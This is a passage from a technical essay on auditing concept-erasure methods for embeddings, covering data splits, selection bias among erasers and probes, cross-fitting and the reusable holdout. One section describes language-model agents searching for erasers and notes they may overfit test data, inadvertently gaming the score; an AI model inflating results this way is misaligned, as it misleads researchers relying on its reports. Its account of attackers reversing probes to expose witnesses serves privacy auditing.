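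Probing separate data kept the comparison between methods fair, as in the Utility experiment. For German and French, removing the direction of greatest variation left a linear AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.600 for LEACE with labels.

### The case for fitting on everything

Suppose the political scientist has 9,933 bill summaries and tweets and wants to cluster only those. If she fits LEACE on all of them, the two sources have identical averages in the data she analyses. If she fits it on a random half, as good practice in prediction would suggest, the averages over the full collection still differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier and with 384-entry vectors. Holding documents back would make her result worse and have no benefit, since she makes no claim about other documents.

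The same reasoning covers some experiments on models. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, asked whether chest X-ray embeddings that reveal a patient's sex, race and age also make it easier to work out whether that patient's records helped train a diagnostic model. They fitted LEACE on all the records of 15,000 patients, including those in the validation and test sets. They call this a "transductive fit" and justify it by saying that they used erasure for analysis, not as a protection to be deployed. The membership inference attack worked as well after erasure as before. That comparison uses the same patients both times, so the eraser doesn't need to generalise. But they also used cross-validated probes on these patients to measure how much demographic information was left. The eraser was fitted on the patients in every fold, so a low score from a linear probe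 would be weak evidence about other patients.

Same-data fitting also suits a third use, training a linear model on the same documents that fitted the eraser, for example to sort them by topic. By the parity result in *LEACE*, the model's average score on those documents is the same for both sources. New documents contain a residual mean difference, but the model's weights have no systematic tendency to align with it. If the residual were as large as the one for German and French, the two sources' average scores on new documents would typically differ by only about 0.04 standard deviations, whereas a probe trained on fresh documents to detect the language could exploit a gap of up to 0.74. A same-data probe is therefore a reasonable proxy for the downstream model, because both are trained on documents in which the erased embeddings have the same mean for both sources.

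Fitting on the whole collection can remove useful content if some classes are very small. If every document came from a different source, equal class averages would require every vector to be identical, so the eraser would delete all the content. Real collections can have a milder version of this problem. Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source from English news articles drawn from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, and search did not improve. The average of three articles mostly reflects their topics, so removing it probably removes subject matter along with house style. They suggest merging similar outlets into broader categories first.

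### Where the defence stops

Neuroscientists who predict disease from brain scans have reached the opposite conclusion. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* argues from theory and experiments that researchers should estimate a confound's effect on the training data alone, as foldwise regression does. This doesn't really contradict the case for the political scientist, because a biomarker is useful only if it works on new patients, whereas her clusters describe documents she already has.

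Document collections rarely stay fixed for long, though. A court publishes new decisions, and a search service adds them to its index using the old eraser. Even if the collection never grows, a user's query is a new text that the eraser was not fitted on. This seems tolerable for search, given how well the held-out queries worked. It matters more if someone trains a new classifier on the added documents, because the classifier can learn the residual difference they contain. The held-out scores of 0.58 to 0.66 then apply to a linear classifier, and the scores of 0.88 to 0.96 to a network.

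Erasing an attribute to keep it secret raises a different problem. Nobody needs to hide that a court summary is in German, since any reader can see it, but an archive might erase the writer's sex from embeddings of anonymous testimonies before publishing them. He and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows some of the labels. Here that could be a reader who recognises some of the witnesses.

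Fitting the eraser on the whole release helps this reader, because a probe trained on the known witnesses then scores below chance on the others, and the reader can reverse its answers. For a balanced collection the size of the bills and tweets, with four fifths of the labels known, the earlier formula gives a simple linear probe 35% accuracy, or 65% after reversal. The archive would therefore expose its witnesses even though the data in use satisfied linear guardedness exactly.

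Fitting the eraser on the release does hinder an attacker who knows nobody in it and trains on similar testimonies from elsewhere. It also hindered the linear attackers in the radiograph experiment, though a neural network still succeeded there. The archive therefore has to decide which attacker worries it more. If it fits the eraser on outside testimonies instead, the labels of its own witnesses don't influence how it edits the vectors, so the reversal disappears, but a residual difference remains that either attacker may be able to learn.

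### An audit for each use

The right check depends on what happens to the vectors after erasure.

| Use | Data for the eraser | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering or searching one fixed collection | The whole collection | Compare the class averages directly; judge clusters or search with topic labels or known matches that the eraser did not use |
| Training a linear model on the fitted documents, then applying it to new ones | The model's training documents | Compare that model's scores for each group on new documents |
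| Adding documents and training new models on them | Existing documents | Train fresh linear and nonlinear probes on new documents and test them on others |
| Publishing a collection to people who hold only similar, outside documents | The whole release | Train attackers on outside documents and test them on the release |
| Publishing a collection to people who know some of its labels | Outside documents, or the release if the audit shows that this is safer | Train attackers on part of the release and test them on the rest; treat scores well below 0.5 as leakage |

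In the first row, a linear probe adds nothing to the comparison of averages. If nonlinear patterns could affect the analysis, a cross-validated neural network can be used to test for them within the collection, although balancing the averages can distort its score too.

The archive should run the last row several times, revealing a different share of the labels each time and including the case where only one witness is unknown. An audit that reveals half the labels may miss a danger that appears when the attacker lacks only a few. The archive should also choose the revealed witnesses realistically, since a reader is more likely to know a group from the same village than a random sample.

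## Iterative and nonlinear erasers: when the audit score chooses the eraser

An archive that tries several erasers will probably keep the one with the lowest audit score. Even with properly split data, that score makes the eraser look better than it is, because the archive used the same test examples to choose the eraser and to judge it. The problem arises easily with erasers that work in rounds, because someone has to decide when to stop. It also affects nonlinear erasers, which have many settings and give a different result on each training run.

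### When to stop projecting

INLP, an iterative method from 2020, trains a new linear classifier in each round and removes the direction it uses, which is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this loop as continuing until no classifier can learn the attribute, but their formal algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. They used 35 rounds for word vectors.

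To stop when accuracy reaches chance, the loop has to measure accuracy on some set of words. The classifier's training words are a poor choice because a classifier with hundreds of weights usually finds some accidental pattern in them, and the loop would keep deleting dimensions to remove such patterns. Held-out words avoid this, but accuracy measured on them is noisy. If the true accuracy levels off at 51% and the measurements have a random error of about one percentage point, a measurement may eventually dip to 50%. The loop then stops, and the 50% goes into the results. Fixing the number of rounds in advance prevents this, provided nobody picked the number by looking at test scores.

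Ravfogel and colleagues had enough data to keep these roles apart. They divided 22,500 labelled words at random into 11,025 for training, 4,725 for development and 6,750 for testing. Where they report that linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, they don't say which split they measured it on, so the passage isn't evidence that they reused data.

Stopping late also has a drawback. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that most of INLP's effects on word vectors appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. It concludes that the later rounds are unlikely to remove subtler traces of bias.

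*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a nonlinear successor to INLP, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which trains a neural network instead of a linear classifier and moves each vector towards the network's decision boundary between the attribute's values. Unlike INLP, IGBP doesn't use up a dimension in every round, so it could continue indefinitely. Its algorithm takes a stopping criterion as an input, which makes the choice of when to stop explicit.

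### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer has 20 erasers, and with unlimited test data a fresh probe would beat the majority guess by 3 percentage points on every one. On a real test set of about 2,400 examples, each measured leakage has a standard error of roughly 1 point. The lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors below zero. If the developer picks the eraser with the lowest measured leakage, that measurement will therefore be about 1.1 points on average instead of 3. The bias comes from picking the lowest score, since each of the 20 measurements is unbiased on its own.

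The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good erasers compared | Average understatement of the winner's leakage, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

These figures assume independent errors. In practice, audits usually score every eraser on the same test examples, so the errors are partly shared, and a shared error cannot make one eraser look better than another. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 1.9 points to 0.9.

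Real differences between the erasers also reduce the bias. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each measurement, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the erasers' true leakage, and $m_k$ the figure from the table for $k$ erasers. If both the errors and the true leakages are normally distributed, the winner's score understates its leakage by

$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With 20 erasers, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, this comes to 0.6 points. The winner really is 5.3 points better than the average eraser, so the comparison was worth making. The developer's only mistake is to report the winning score as if no other eraser had been tested.

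### Choosing a step by its distance from chance

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose *MANCE*, a nonlinear eraser that also works in rounds. A neural network is trained to predict the attribute. For each vector, the network's gradient gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. MANCE keeps only the part of this direction along which neighbouring unedited vectors also vary, on the theory that such edits do less damage to other concepts. It then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The process runs for 60 rounds, and the network is retrained from scratch every eight. The fullest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the classes differ in spread.

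The tests on text cover 13 language models and three concepts: gender in the biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each combination, Avitan and colleagues fit the eraser on 7,200 examples, use 2,400 validation examples to decide when to stop training the probes, and score every step on 2,400 test examples. Leakage is the test accuracy of a newly trained neural network minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. To measure the damage from erasure, they train a second classifier to predict a control concept, such as profession. They set a limit on that damage and, among the steps within it, report the one whose leakage is closest to zero.

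So Avitan and colleagues use the test part both to choose the step and to score it. They state this rule openly and apply it to the other iterative erasers too. LEACE produces only one result, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The table gives their results when the control concept may lose at most 3 points of accuracy. "At chance" means within half a point of the majority guess.

| Eraser | Average leakage, in points | Settings within the limit, out of 39 | Settings at chance |
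|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Picking a lucky step cannot explain a lead of 9 or 18 points when the standard error is about 1 point. It could more easily explain a finding that leakage is at chance. If the true leakage were 1 point at each of 20 steps and the errors were independent, the step closest to zero would show a leakage of only about 0.1 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring steps have similar vectors and so similar errors. On the face images, where each test set has only 300 examples, the standard error can be as large as 2.9 points.

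A second possible bias comes from the probes' training data. The validation examples are used only to decide when training stops, and the test examples only to score the result, so the probes seem to train on the same 7,200 examples used to fit the eraser. If so, they are same-data probes and may understate the leakage in new examples. Choosing the step on validation data would not correct this.

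A probe can also score at chance because it trained poorly. In the gender tests, the selected MANCE++ score equals the majority rate of 53.9% for most of the 13 models, as it would if the probe gave everyone the same answer. There may have been nothing left to find, or the probe may not have trained properly. The results for Gemma-3-12B suggest that such training failures do happen. The probe scored exactly 53.9% after LEACE, but 60.6% after LEACE and the removal of two more directions. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed something. A rule that selects the step closest to chance will favour any step where the probe fails this way. Training several probes at each step and keeping the highest score would make such failures less likely to matter.

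Avitan and colleagues do guard against another kind of selection. Each average includes only the settings in which the eraser stayed within the damage limit, so an eraser that qualifies only in easy settings can look good. In the hardest test on faces, with a limit of 1 point, average leakage was 0.0 for Obliviator and 0.5 for MANCE++. But Obliviator's average covered only 2 of the 40 attributes, compared with 19 for MANCE++. Avitan and colleagues print these counts beside the averages and warn readers to consider them together.

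### Choosing the strongest probe

Choosing a probe by its test score errs in the opposite direction, by overstating leakage. If 20 probes are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.9 points. A hospital deciding whether to release embeddings may prefer this error to understating leakage. But it can make a good eraser look leaky, and it distorts comparisons if one eraser is tested with more probes than another.

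Simai and colleagues, whose autoencoder is meant to make the vectors independent of the attribute, select both probes and erasers. They tuned the weights in the training objective on validation data, then trained each configuration with five random seeds. For each result, they trained the probe three times and counted the highest accuracy as the leakage. They reported the seed with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage. They used this protocol, which comes from the work on Obliviator, for every method. They don't say which split they used to score the seeds.

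Taking the highest of three probe scores raises the reported leakage, and taking the best of five seeds tends to lower it. If every probe run had an independent error of the same size and leakage alone decided the best seed, the two biases would almost exactly cancel. This cancellation is unreliable in practice because the three runs share an eraser and test examples, and task accuracy also affects the choice of seed.

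With enough test data, the bias from sampling error becomes negligible. The usual test split of the biographies has about 99,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 points. Choosing the best of five seeds on this split would understate the leakage by less than 0.2 points because of sampling error. Random variation between the probe's training runs could add to this, however large the test set.

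Simai and colleagues also varied the length of training. As they increased it from 200 to 500 passes through the data, gender accuracy on the biographies fell steadily from 60.36% to 54.67%, and profession accuracy fell from 76.32% to 72.29%. They chose 500 passes because that length removed the most gender information. A steady fall of nearly six points looks like a real improvement in erasure, unlike a single low score in an otherwise flat series.

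For their main results, they used a neural network with five hidden layers, the strongest probe they found in a search. The paper doesn't name the split used for this search either. They then tested the same erased vectors with other kinds of probe. The table shows the probes' accuracies for gender in the biographies and for race in two collections of tweets, where the race labels are based on dialect.

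| Probe | Biographies | Tweets labelled for mentions | Tweets labelled for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

A nearest-neighbours probe predicts the most common label among the most similar training examples. On the first collection of tweets, it beat the majority guess by 7.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-layer network. On the second, it did worse than the majority guess. An audit that relies on one kind of probe can therefore miss leakage, even if that probe did best on another dataset.

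An attacker may also know how the eraser works. Simai and colleagues tested an earlier method that edits vectors with an invertible map in their experiments on changing toxicity. Fresh probes identified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the edited vectors and 84.9% after the researchers reversed the map. An invertible map cannot destroy information, so the lower score reflected the probes' limitations. The set of probes should include one that uses whatever the owner has published about the eraser.

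Simai and colleagues also ran a test that needs no trained probe. On held-out tweets, they computed the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures dependence between the vectors and the race labels, and compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples. If the vectors and labels were independent, about one subsample in 20 would show dependence by chance at the threshold they used. With 1,000 tweets per subsample, none did. With 2,000 tweets, 4 of the 20 did in each collection, and with 5,000, 13 did in one and 10 in the other. Some information about race therefore remained, but an auditor with only 1,000 tweets would probably have missed it.

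### Agents that search for erasers

Automated research can multiply the number of candidate erasers. d_model, a group working on AI agents for interpretability research, had language-model agents try to invent erasers that outperform existing ones under the same experimental constraints. In a summary on LessWrong, the group claims that it is possible to beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally precise edits. It also concludes that agents can do good research of this kind if they have a good quantitative target. The summary gives no leakage figures or data splits, so it is not evidence that the search reused its test data.

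In any search of this kind, an agent that sees each score before it proposes the next candidate can combine what it learns about the test labels from all the scores, as well as pick the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose it is looking for a probe and submits 100 lists of random guesses for 2,400 test examples, half of them positive, and learns only the accuracy of each list. The best list will be right about 52.6% of the time. If the agent reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote over all 100, the vote will be right about 56% of the time on these examples and 50% of the time on any others.

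An agent can do this unintentionally. If it keeps every small change that improves the score, some of those changes will fit chance patterns in the test set. This makes leakage look larger when the agent is searching for probes and smaller when it is searching for erasers.

### A test part opened once

The standard remedy is to make every choice on a separate validation part. An erasure audit then needs four parts, one to fit the erasers, one to train the probes, one to choose among them and one for the final test. The developer uses the validation part to choose the number of rounds, the settings, the seed and the kind of probe, then fixes the eraser and the probe and scores them once on the test part. In the example with 20 equally good erasers, the winner would still show a leakage of about 1.1 points on the validation part, but its leakage on the test part would average the true 3 points.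 Reporting both scores lets readers see how much selection made the winner's leakage look lower than it was.

MANCE would need only modest changes. The developer could set aside some of the 7,200 training examples for the probes, choose among the 60 steps on validation data, and report only the chosen step's test score. When choosing the step, the developer should measure both leakage and damage to the control concept on validation data, because noise can also make a step that exceeds the damage limit appear to meet it. A separate portion of the validation data should be used to decide when to stop training the probes.

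If a disappointing test score leads the developer to revise the eraser, the test part has become a second validation part, and the next version needs new test data. An agent that proposes hundreds of versions would therefore need a lot of test data.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit how much an analyst learns about held-out data. The analyst works freely with one part of the data, while only a program can access the other part, the holdout. For each query, the program compares the scores on the two parts. If they differ by less than a threshold, which itself has noise added, the program returns the score from the analyst's part, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. Dwork and colleagues prove that the program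 can then answer a very large number of queries reliably, as long as only a limited number of them exceed the threshold.

For example, if the threshold is 3 points and an eraser's leakage is 1 point on the agent's validation part and 2 points on the holdout, the program would return 1. If the holdout leakage were 6 points instead, the program would return a number near 6, and the agent would learn that its eraser had fitted chance patterns in the validation part.

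The score from the agent's own part has to come from a fresh probe tested on examples outside the fitting sample. A linear same-data probe would score at chance for every eraser that equalises the class averages. Every eraser with substantial linear leakage on the holdout would then trigger a disagreement, and the allowance would soon run out.

The method also loses precision. A program with a threshold of 3 points cannot reliably distinguish an eraser that leaks 2 points from one that leaks nothing, and a narrower threshold needs a larger holdout. The method is better suited to limiting overfitting to the holdout during a long search than to certifying the eraser that the search finds. Certification still needs a test part that neither the agent nor the program has used.

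## Cross-fitting: rotating the data without reusing it

Using separate data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test the probe leaves fewer examples for each. Suppose an audit divides 10,000 labelled biographies into three equal parts of about 3,333. With less data, the eraser leaks more of the concept and the probe is weaker. The score is also noisier, because the test covers only a third of the people. Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss by repeating the audit with the parts in different roles, so that every example serves in each role but never in two during the same run.

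The table shows the effect under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, with 768 dimensions and classes two standard deviations apart. "Best linear probe" is the accuracy of a probe with unlimited fresh data, which measures what the eraser left behind. If the eraser were fitted on all 10,000 examples, this probe would reach 61% accuracy.

| Division of the 10,000 examples | Fit the eraser | Train the probe | Tested over all runs | Best linear probe | The audit's own probe |
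|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal parts, no rotation | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 67% | 61% |
| Five test folds, the rest halved | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 66% | 61% |
| Five test folds, the rest divided 80/20 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 63% | 56% |

Rotation helps the test most. Near chance, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.010 when measured on 3,333 examples and about 0.006 when measured on all 10,000. The eraser and the probe gain less because the data outside the test fold still has to be split between them.

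### An idea from econometrics

The name comes from work on treatment effects. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, consider problems such as measuring how much a training course raises people's earnings. Their leading example is the model

$$Y = \theta T + g(X) + U$$

where $Y$ is a person's earnings, $T$ records whether the person took the course, $X$ is a long list of background characteristics and $U$ is everything else. The economist wants only $\theta$, the effect of the course. To get it, she trains a machine-learning model to estimate $g$, subtracts its prediction from each person's earnings, and relates what is left to $T$. She also predicts $T$ from $X$ and uses only the part of $T$ that the prediction misses.

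If she trains the model on the same people, subtracting its prediction removes some of the course's effect, because a flexible model memorises a little of each person's actual earnings, including the part due to the course. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated an artificial case in which the model is extremely accurate but still contains a tiny share of each person's own outcome. Their estimates of $\theta$ fell well below the true value. The bias grows relative to the random error as the sample gets larger.

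Their remedy, which they call cross-fitting, is to estimate $g$ on one half of the people and $\theta$ on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. In the simulation it removed the bias, and the estimates varied about as much as those from the full sample. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) gives a version with any number of folds, and warns that overfitting bias can easily arise "with the data scientist being even unaware of it". *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) traces the idea to statistical work of the 1980s, and describes the fault that cross-fitting prevents as "a form of double-dipping".

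### The procedure for an eraser

The economist needs separate data for two steps, fitting the prediction model and computing the final estimate. An erasure audit needs separate data for three, because it has to fit an eraser, train a probe, and then test that probe.

1. Divide the people into $K$ folds with the same share of each class.
2. Set one fold aside for testing and divide the remaining people into halves A and B.
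3. Fit the eraser on A and apply it to B and to the test fold.
4. Train the probe on the erased B and compute its AUROC on the erased test fold.
5. Swap the halves, so that B fits a new eraser and A trains a new probe, and compute the AUROC on the same test fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every fold and average the $2K$ scores.

If $\mathrm{AUC}_k(A, B)$ is the score on fold $k$ with the eraser from A and the probe from B, the result is

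$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathrm{AUC}_k(A,B)+\mathrm{AUC}_k(B,A)\big]$$

With five folds, this takes ten runs. Each example helps fit the eraser in four of them, helps train the probe in four others, and serves as a test case in the remaining two.

The analyst should compute the AUROC within each fold and average the results, as He and colleagues do, instead of pooling the scores from all the probes. Different probes may use different scales, so a woman's score from one may not be comparable with a man's score from another. Pooling can also bring back a below-chance result. Suppose no gender information is left, and each probe gives everyone the same score, the share of women in its training data. If the folds aren't perfectly balanced, a test fold with more women leaves fewer for training, so everyone in that fold gets a lower score. Women then tend to rank below men when the scores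 are pooled.

The analyst has to fix the number of training rounds, the penalty on the weights and all other settings in advance, or have the program choose them within each run from A and B alone. Every example is a test case in some run, so an analyst who adjusts the eraser after seeing the average has no untouched data left for a final check.

He and colleagues use part of this scheme. They rotate the test fold, but they always fit the eraser on part A and train the attackers on part B, and they don't describe swapping the two. A simple swap wouldn't suit their 80/20 division, because it would fit the eraser on the smaller part. They could instead cut the data outside the test fold into five pieces and train the attackers on each piece once, which takes 25 runs per audit. That is practical for a closed-form eraser such as LEACE. Their 5,100 runs on the face images took about 50 seconds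 each on average, including training all probes and attackers. For an eraser that trains a neural network over many rounds, 25 runs may be too many.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies the full swap, with two halves, to a related measurement. The paper studies when a language model learns concepts such as parts of speech. Wang and colleagues train linear probes on versions of the model saved at different points in training. They measure how readable a concept is by taking the probe's accuracy and subtracting what it could achieve by memorising words. The probe's weights also define a set of directions for the concept, and they measure how strongly the model's training signal concentrates on those directions. The two measurements might rise together only because both come from the same probe.

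To check this, they split the training sentences for part of speech into two sets of about 88,000 words each and trained separate probes on them, using Pythia-410M. They took the directions from one set and the accuracy from the other, then swapped. With the directions from the first set, the training signal peaked around step 421 and accuracy rose fastest around step 382. The swap gave nearly the same interval. The model was saved only at steps roughly a factor of two apart, which is too coarse to resolve either gap. The original analysis had also found no clear gap, so reusing the probe did not produce that result. The check covers one of the 12 concepts they studied and did not involve an eraser.

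### The tempting shortcut

An analyst could use five erasers instead of ten by erasing each fold with an eraser fitted on the other four. She would then pool the erased folds and cross-validate a probe on them. No eraser is applied to its own fitting sample, and the procedure follows cross-fitting for treatment effects almost exactly, but it fails because the test fold has helped to fit the erasers for all four training folds.

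To see the result, write $\delta$ for the true difference between the class averages and $\varepsilon_k$ for the sampling error in fold $k$, so that the difference in fold $k$ before erasure is $\delta + \varepsilon_k$. The eraser for that fold estimates the difference from the other folds as

$$\hat\delta_{-k} = \delta + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\varepsilon_j$$

and sends this estimate to zero. Applied to fold $k$, it can leave only the discrepancy between the fold's own difference and the estimate. If the attribute is strong, all the erasers delete nearly the same single direction. Apart from that direction, the difference that remains in fold $k$ is

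$$g_k \approx \varepsilon_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\varepsilon_j$$

The differences sum to zero over all the folds, because each error $\varepsilon_j$ appears once with a plus sign, in its own fold, and $K-1$ times with a minus sign and a weight of $1/(K-1)$. They also sum to zero after fitting a single eraser on the whole collection. With five folds, the difference in the test fold is again four times as large as in the training folds and points the opposite way.

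The effect is larger than with a single eraser. The error in one fold has variance $20/n$ per dimension, and the average error of the other four has variance $5/n$. The two are independent, so $g_k$ has variance $25/n$ and a length of about $5\sqrt{d/n}$. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples in total, that is 1.39 standard deviations, and the expected accuracy of a mean-difference probe is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{5}{2}\sqrt{d/n}\right) = \Phi(-0.69) \approx 0.24$$

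The corresponding AUROC is about 0.16. For $K$ folds the accuracy is $\Phi\big(-K\sqrt{d/((K-1)\,n)}\big)$:

| Folds | One eraser fitted on everything | Each fold erased with the others' eraser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 29% |
| 5 | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% |

These figures are calculated for an idealised case, not measured. With five folds and classes that start two standard deviations apart, including the terms that the approximation drops hardly changes the result. Real embeddings would give different numbers, but the cancellation doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption.

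The pooled vectors would also be unsafe to publish. Suppose an attacker knows the labels of a random four fifths of the people. By the same calculation, a simple probe trained on those people would be right about 29% of the time on the rest, so the attacker could reverse its answers and be right about 71% of the time. Publishing the pooled vectors would be no safer than publishing vectors from a single eraser fitted on everyone.

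The same pattern works for treatment effects because the economist's last step estimates only one number. Her folds also share data, since each prediction model learns from the people in other folds, but this creates only a slight dependence in that number. In the erasure shortcut, the dependence is just as slight in each dimension, and a probe that used a single dimension would score about 49%. But the shortcut's last step trains a classifier with 768 weights, which adds up the reversed differences in all the dimensions, and together they are large enough to lower the score to 24%.

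The economist is further protected because she also subtracts a prediction of who takes the course. An error in one prediction model then matters mainly when multiplied by an error in the other, and the product of two small errors is usually negligible. The eraser lacks this protection because an error in the estimated class difference directly changes the vectors.

In each run, the correct procedure avoids the problem by fitting one eraser on A and applying it to both B and the test fold. The residual mean difference is then the same in both, so a probe that learns it from B can use it on the test fold.

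### Which eraser the average describes

After a cross-fitted audit, the owner will usually fit a final eraser on all 10,000 examples and release it, though the audit never tested it. The audit's ten scores come from ten other erasers, each fitted on 4,000 examples, so their average estimates how well the erasure *procedure* works with that much data.

For linear leakage, this makes the release look worse than it is. In the example, the audit's probes are right 61% of the time. An attacker with the same 4,000 training examples would be right about 56% of the time against the final eraser, which is fitted on more data and so leaves a smaller residual. The 80/20 division in the first table also gives 56%, but only because its weaker probe offsets its leakier eraser. An attacker with many more than 4,000 examples would do better than the 80/20 audit suggests.

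For Chernozhukov and colleagues, averaging the estimates from the two halves may regain the full efficiency of the sample, because a slightly worse prediction model barely affects $\theta$. An erasure audit can't regain it this way, because it measures the quality of the eraser, which depends directly on how many examples the eraser was fitted on.

The owner can estimate the difference by repeating the audit with smaller versions of A, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, while keeping B and the test fold the same. If the attribute is strong and estimation error is the only cause of leakage, doubling A should roughly halve the squared residual, and the owner can extend the trend to 10,000. If the score stays flat, more fitting data won't help. The score would probably stay flat for the neural-network attacks on the face images, where most of the leakage was nonlinear.

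An owner who needs to evaluate one particular eraser can collect new labelled examples after fitting it, or can instead release one of the ten erasers that the audit has already tested. An eraser from the audit was fitted on fewer examples, and its score comes from a single test fold. The owner should pick it at random or by a rule fixed beforehand, not by its score.

The individual scores are also worth reporting, because an average AUROC of 0.55 could come from ten erasers that all leak a little, or from nine that leak nothing and one that fails completely. In the second case, the final eraser might also fail. Even two scores can be informative. In the Utility experiment, swapping the two training halves would have given a second result for every method and shown how much the comparison depended on which half was used to find the directions.

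### How certain the average is

The ten scores are not independent. Both scores from a swap come from the same test people, and with five folds, the training data for any two test folds overlaps by three quarters. Dividing the spread of the scores by $\sqrt{10}$, as if they were independent, will therefore usually understate the uncertainty in their average.

He and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling people within each test fold 1,000 times and recomputing the scores. They note that this captures chance variation in the test data but not variation from retraining the probes and attackers.

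Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, work out when one can safely leave that variation out. They test whether a classifier's reported probabilities are right by randomly drawing a second label for each example from those probabilities, then training another classifier to tell the real labels from the drawn ones. If the probabilities are right, the second classifier can't tell them apart, and its AUROC is 0.5. An erasure audit has the same form, with women's and men's erased vectors in place of the real and drawn labels. Chen and Lei don't discuss erasure, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

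In their cross-fitted test, they train the second classifier on all folds but one, compute its AUROC on the remaining fold, and average over the folds. They prove that for large samples this average is approximately normal, and that its standard error can be computed from the variation within the test folds alone. The average is centred on the mean of the trained classifiers' true AUROCs, which are the scores those classifiers would get with unlimited test data. A confidence interval therefore applies only to these classifiers, not to others the procedure might have produced.

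The proof needs three conditions. The scores must not pile up at a single value, which random tie-breaking can ensure. Their variation must not vanish as the sample grows. And training must be stable, meaning that when one of $n$ training examples is replaced, the change in a new example's score shrinks at least slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In an audit, stability would have to hold for the eraser and the probe together.

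When little of the attribute remains, a mean-difference probe's weights are mostly sampling noise. By the Gaussian arithmetic used above, replacing one of its $m$ training examples then changes a new person's score by about $\sqrt{2/m}$ of the scores' standard deviation. This change is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, just too large for the stability condition. If a clear difference remains, the weights become more stable and the change shrinks much faster as $m$ grows, so the theorem is better supported in that case.

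Simulations suggest that the borderline case may do little harm in practice. Chen and Lei ran 500 trials at each of three sample sizes from 1,000 to 3,000, with 200 features and no true difference to detect, so a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of trials. The cross-fitted test gave one in 3.6% to 5.2% of trials and a single-split test in 4.4% to 5.4%, both within the range expected by chance from 500 trials. When there was a true difference, the cross-fitted test detected it more often than the single-split test. These trials had no eraser, so anyone relying on the interval for an audit should run a similar simulation with one.

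An owner may care less about whether leakage is exactly zero than about whether it exceeds some tolerable amount. Chen and Lei's test allows for this, and they also suggest reporting the largest amount that the data rule out. If $\bar T$ is the average AUROC and $\hat\sigma$ the estimated variation, then with 95% confidence the best possible classifier beats chance by at least

$$\bar T - 0.5 - 1.64\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

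One test of this used images of handwritten digits. A random forest and XGBoost both classified 95% of the images correctly, but the lower bound on the error in their probabilities was 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost, so the random forest's probabilities were worse.

For an eraser, the bound can prove that an attribute leaks but never that it doesn't, because a poor probe gives a poor bound.

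### Alternatives to rotating the data

Rotation still requires enough examples for three roles in each run. The chest radiographs include only 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so splitting them equally would leave about 57 for each role. Statisticians have developed methods that don't set any examples aside. These methods come from selective inference, the study of how to draw valid conclusions from data that have already shaped the analysis.

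One approach is to reuse the data but condition on which eraser they were used to select. Suppose a developer tests 20 erasers and eraser 7 gets the lowest score. The developer estimates how much lower its score would be expected to be given that it came out lowest, and corrects for the difference. This requires the scores of all 20 candidates, a good estimate of how their errors are correlated, and a simple selection rule. A person or an AI agent who revises the eraser after each score follows no such rule, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

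Conditioning doesn't help to check an eraser for a residual mean difference on the sample used to fit it. If the classes are Gaussian with a known, shared covariance, the estimate $\hat\delta$ that the eraser uses contains all the sample's information about the true difference $\delta$. Once we condition on $\hat\delta$, the distribution of the data no longer depends on $\delta$, so the remaining variation can't be used to test for a residual difference.

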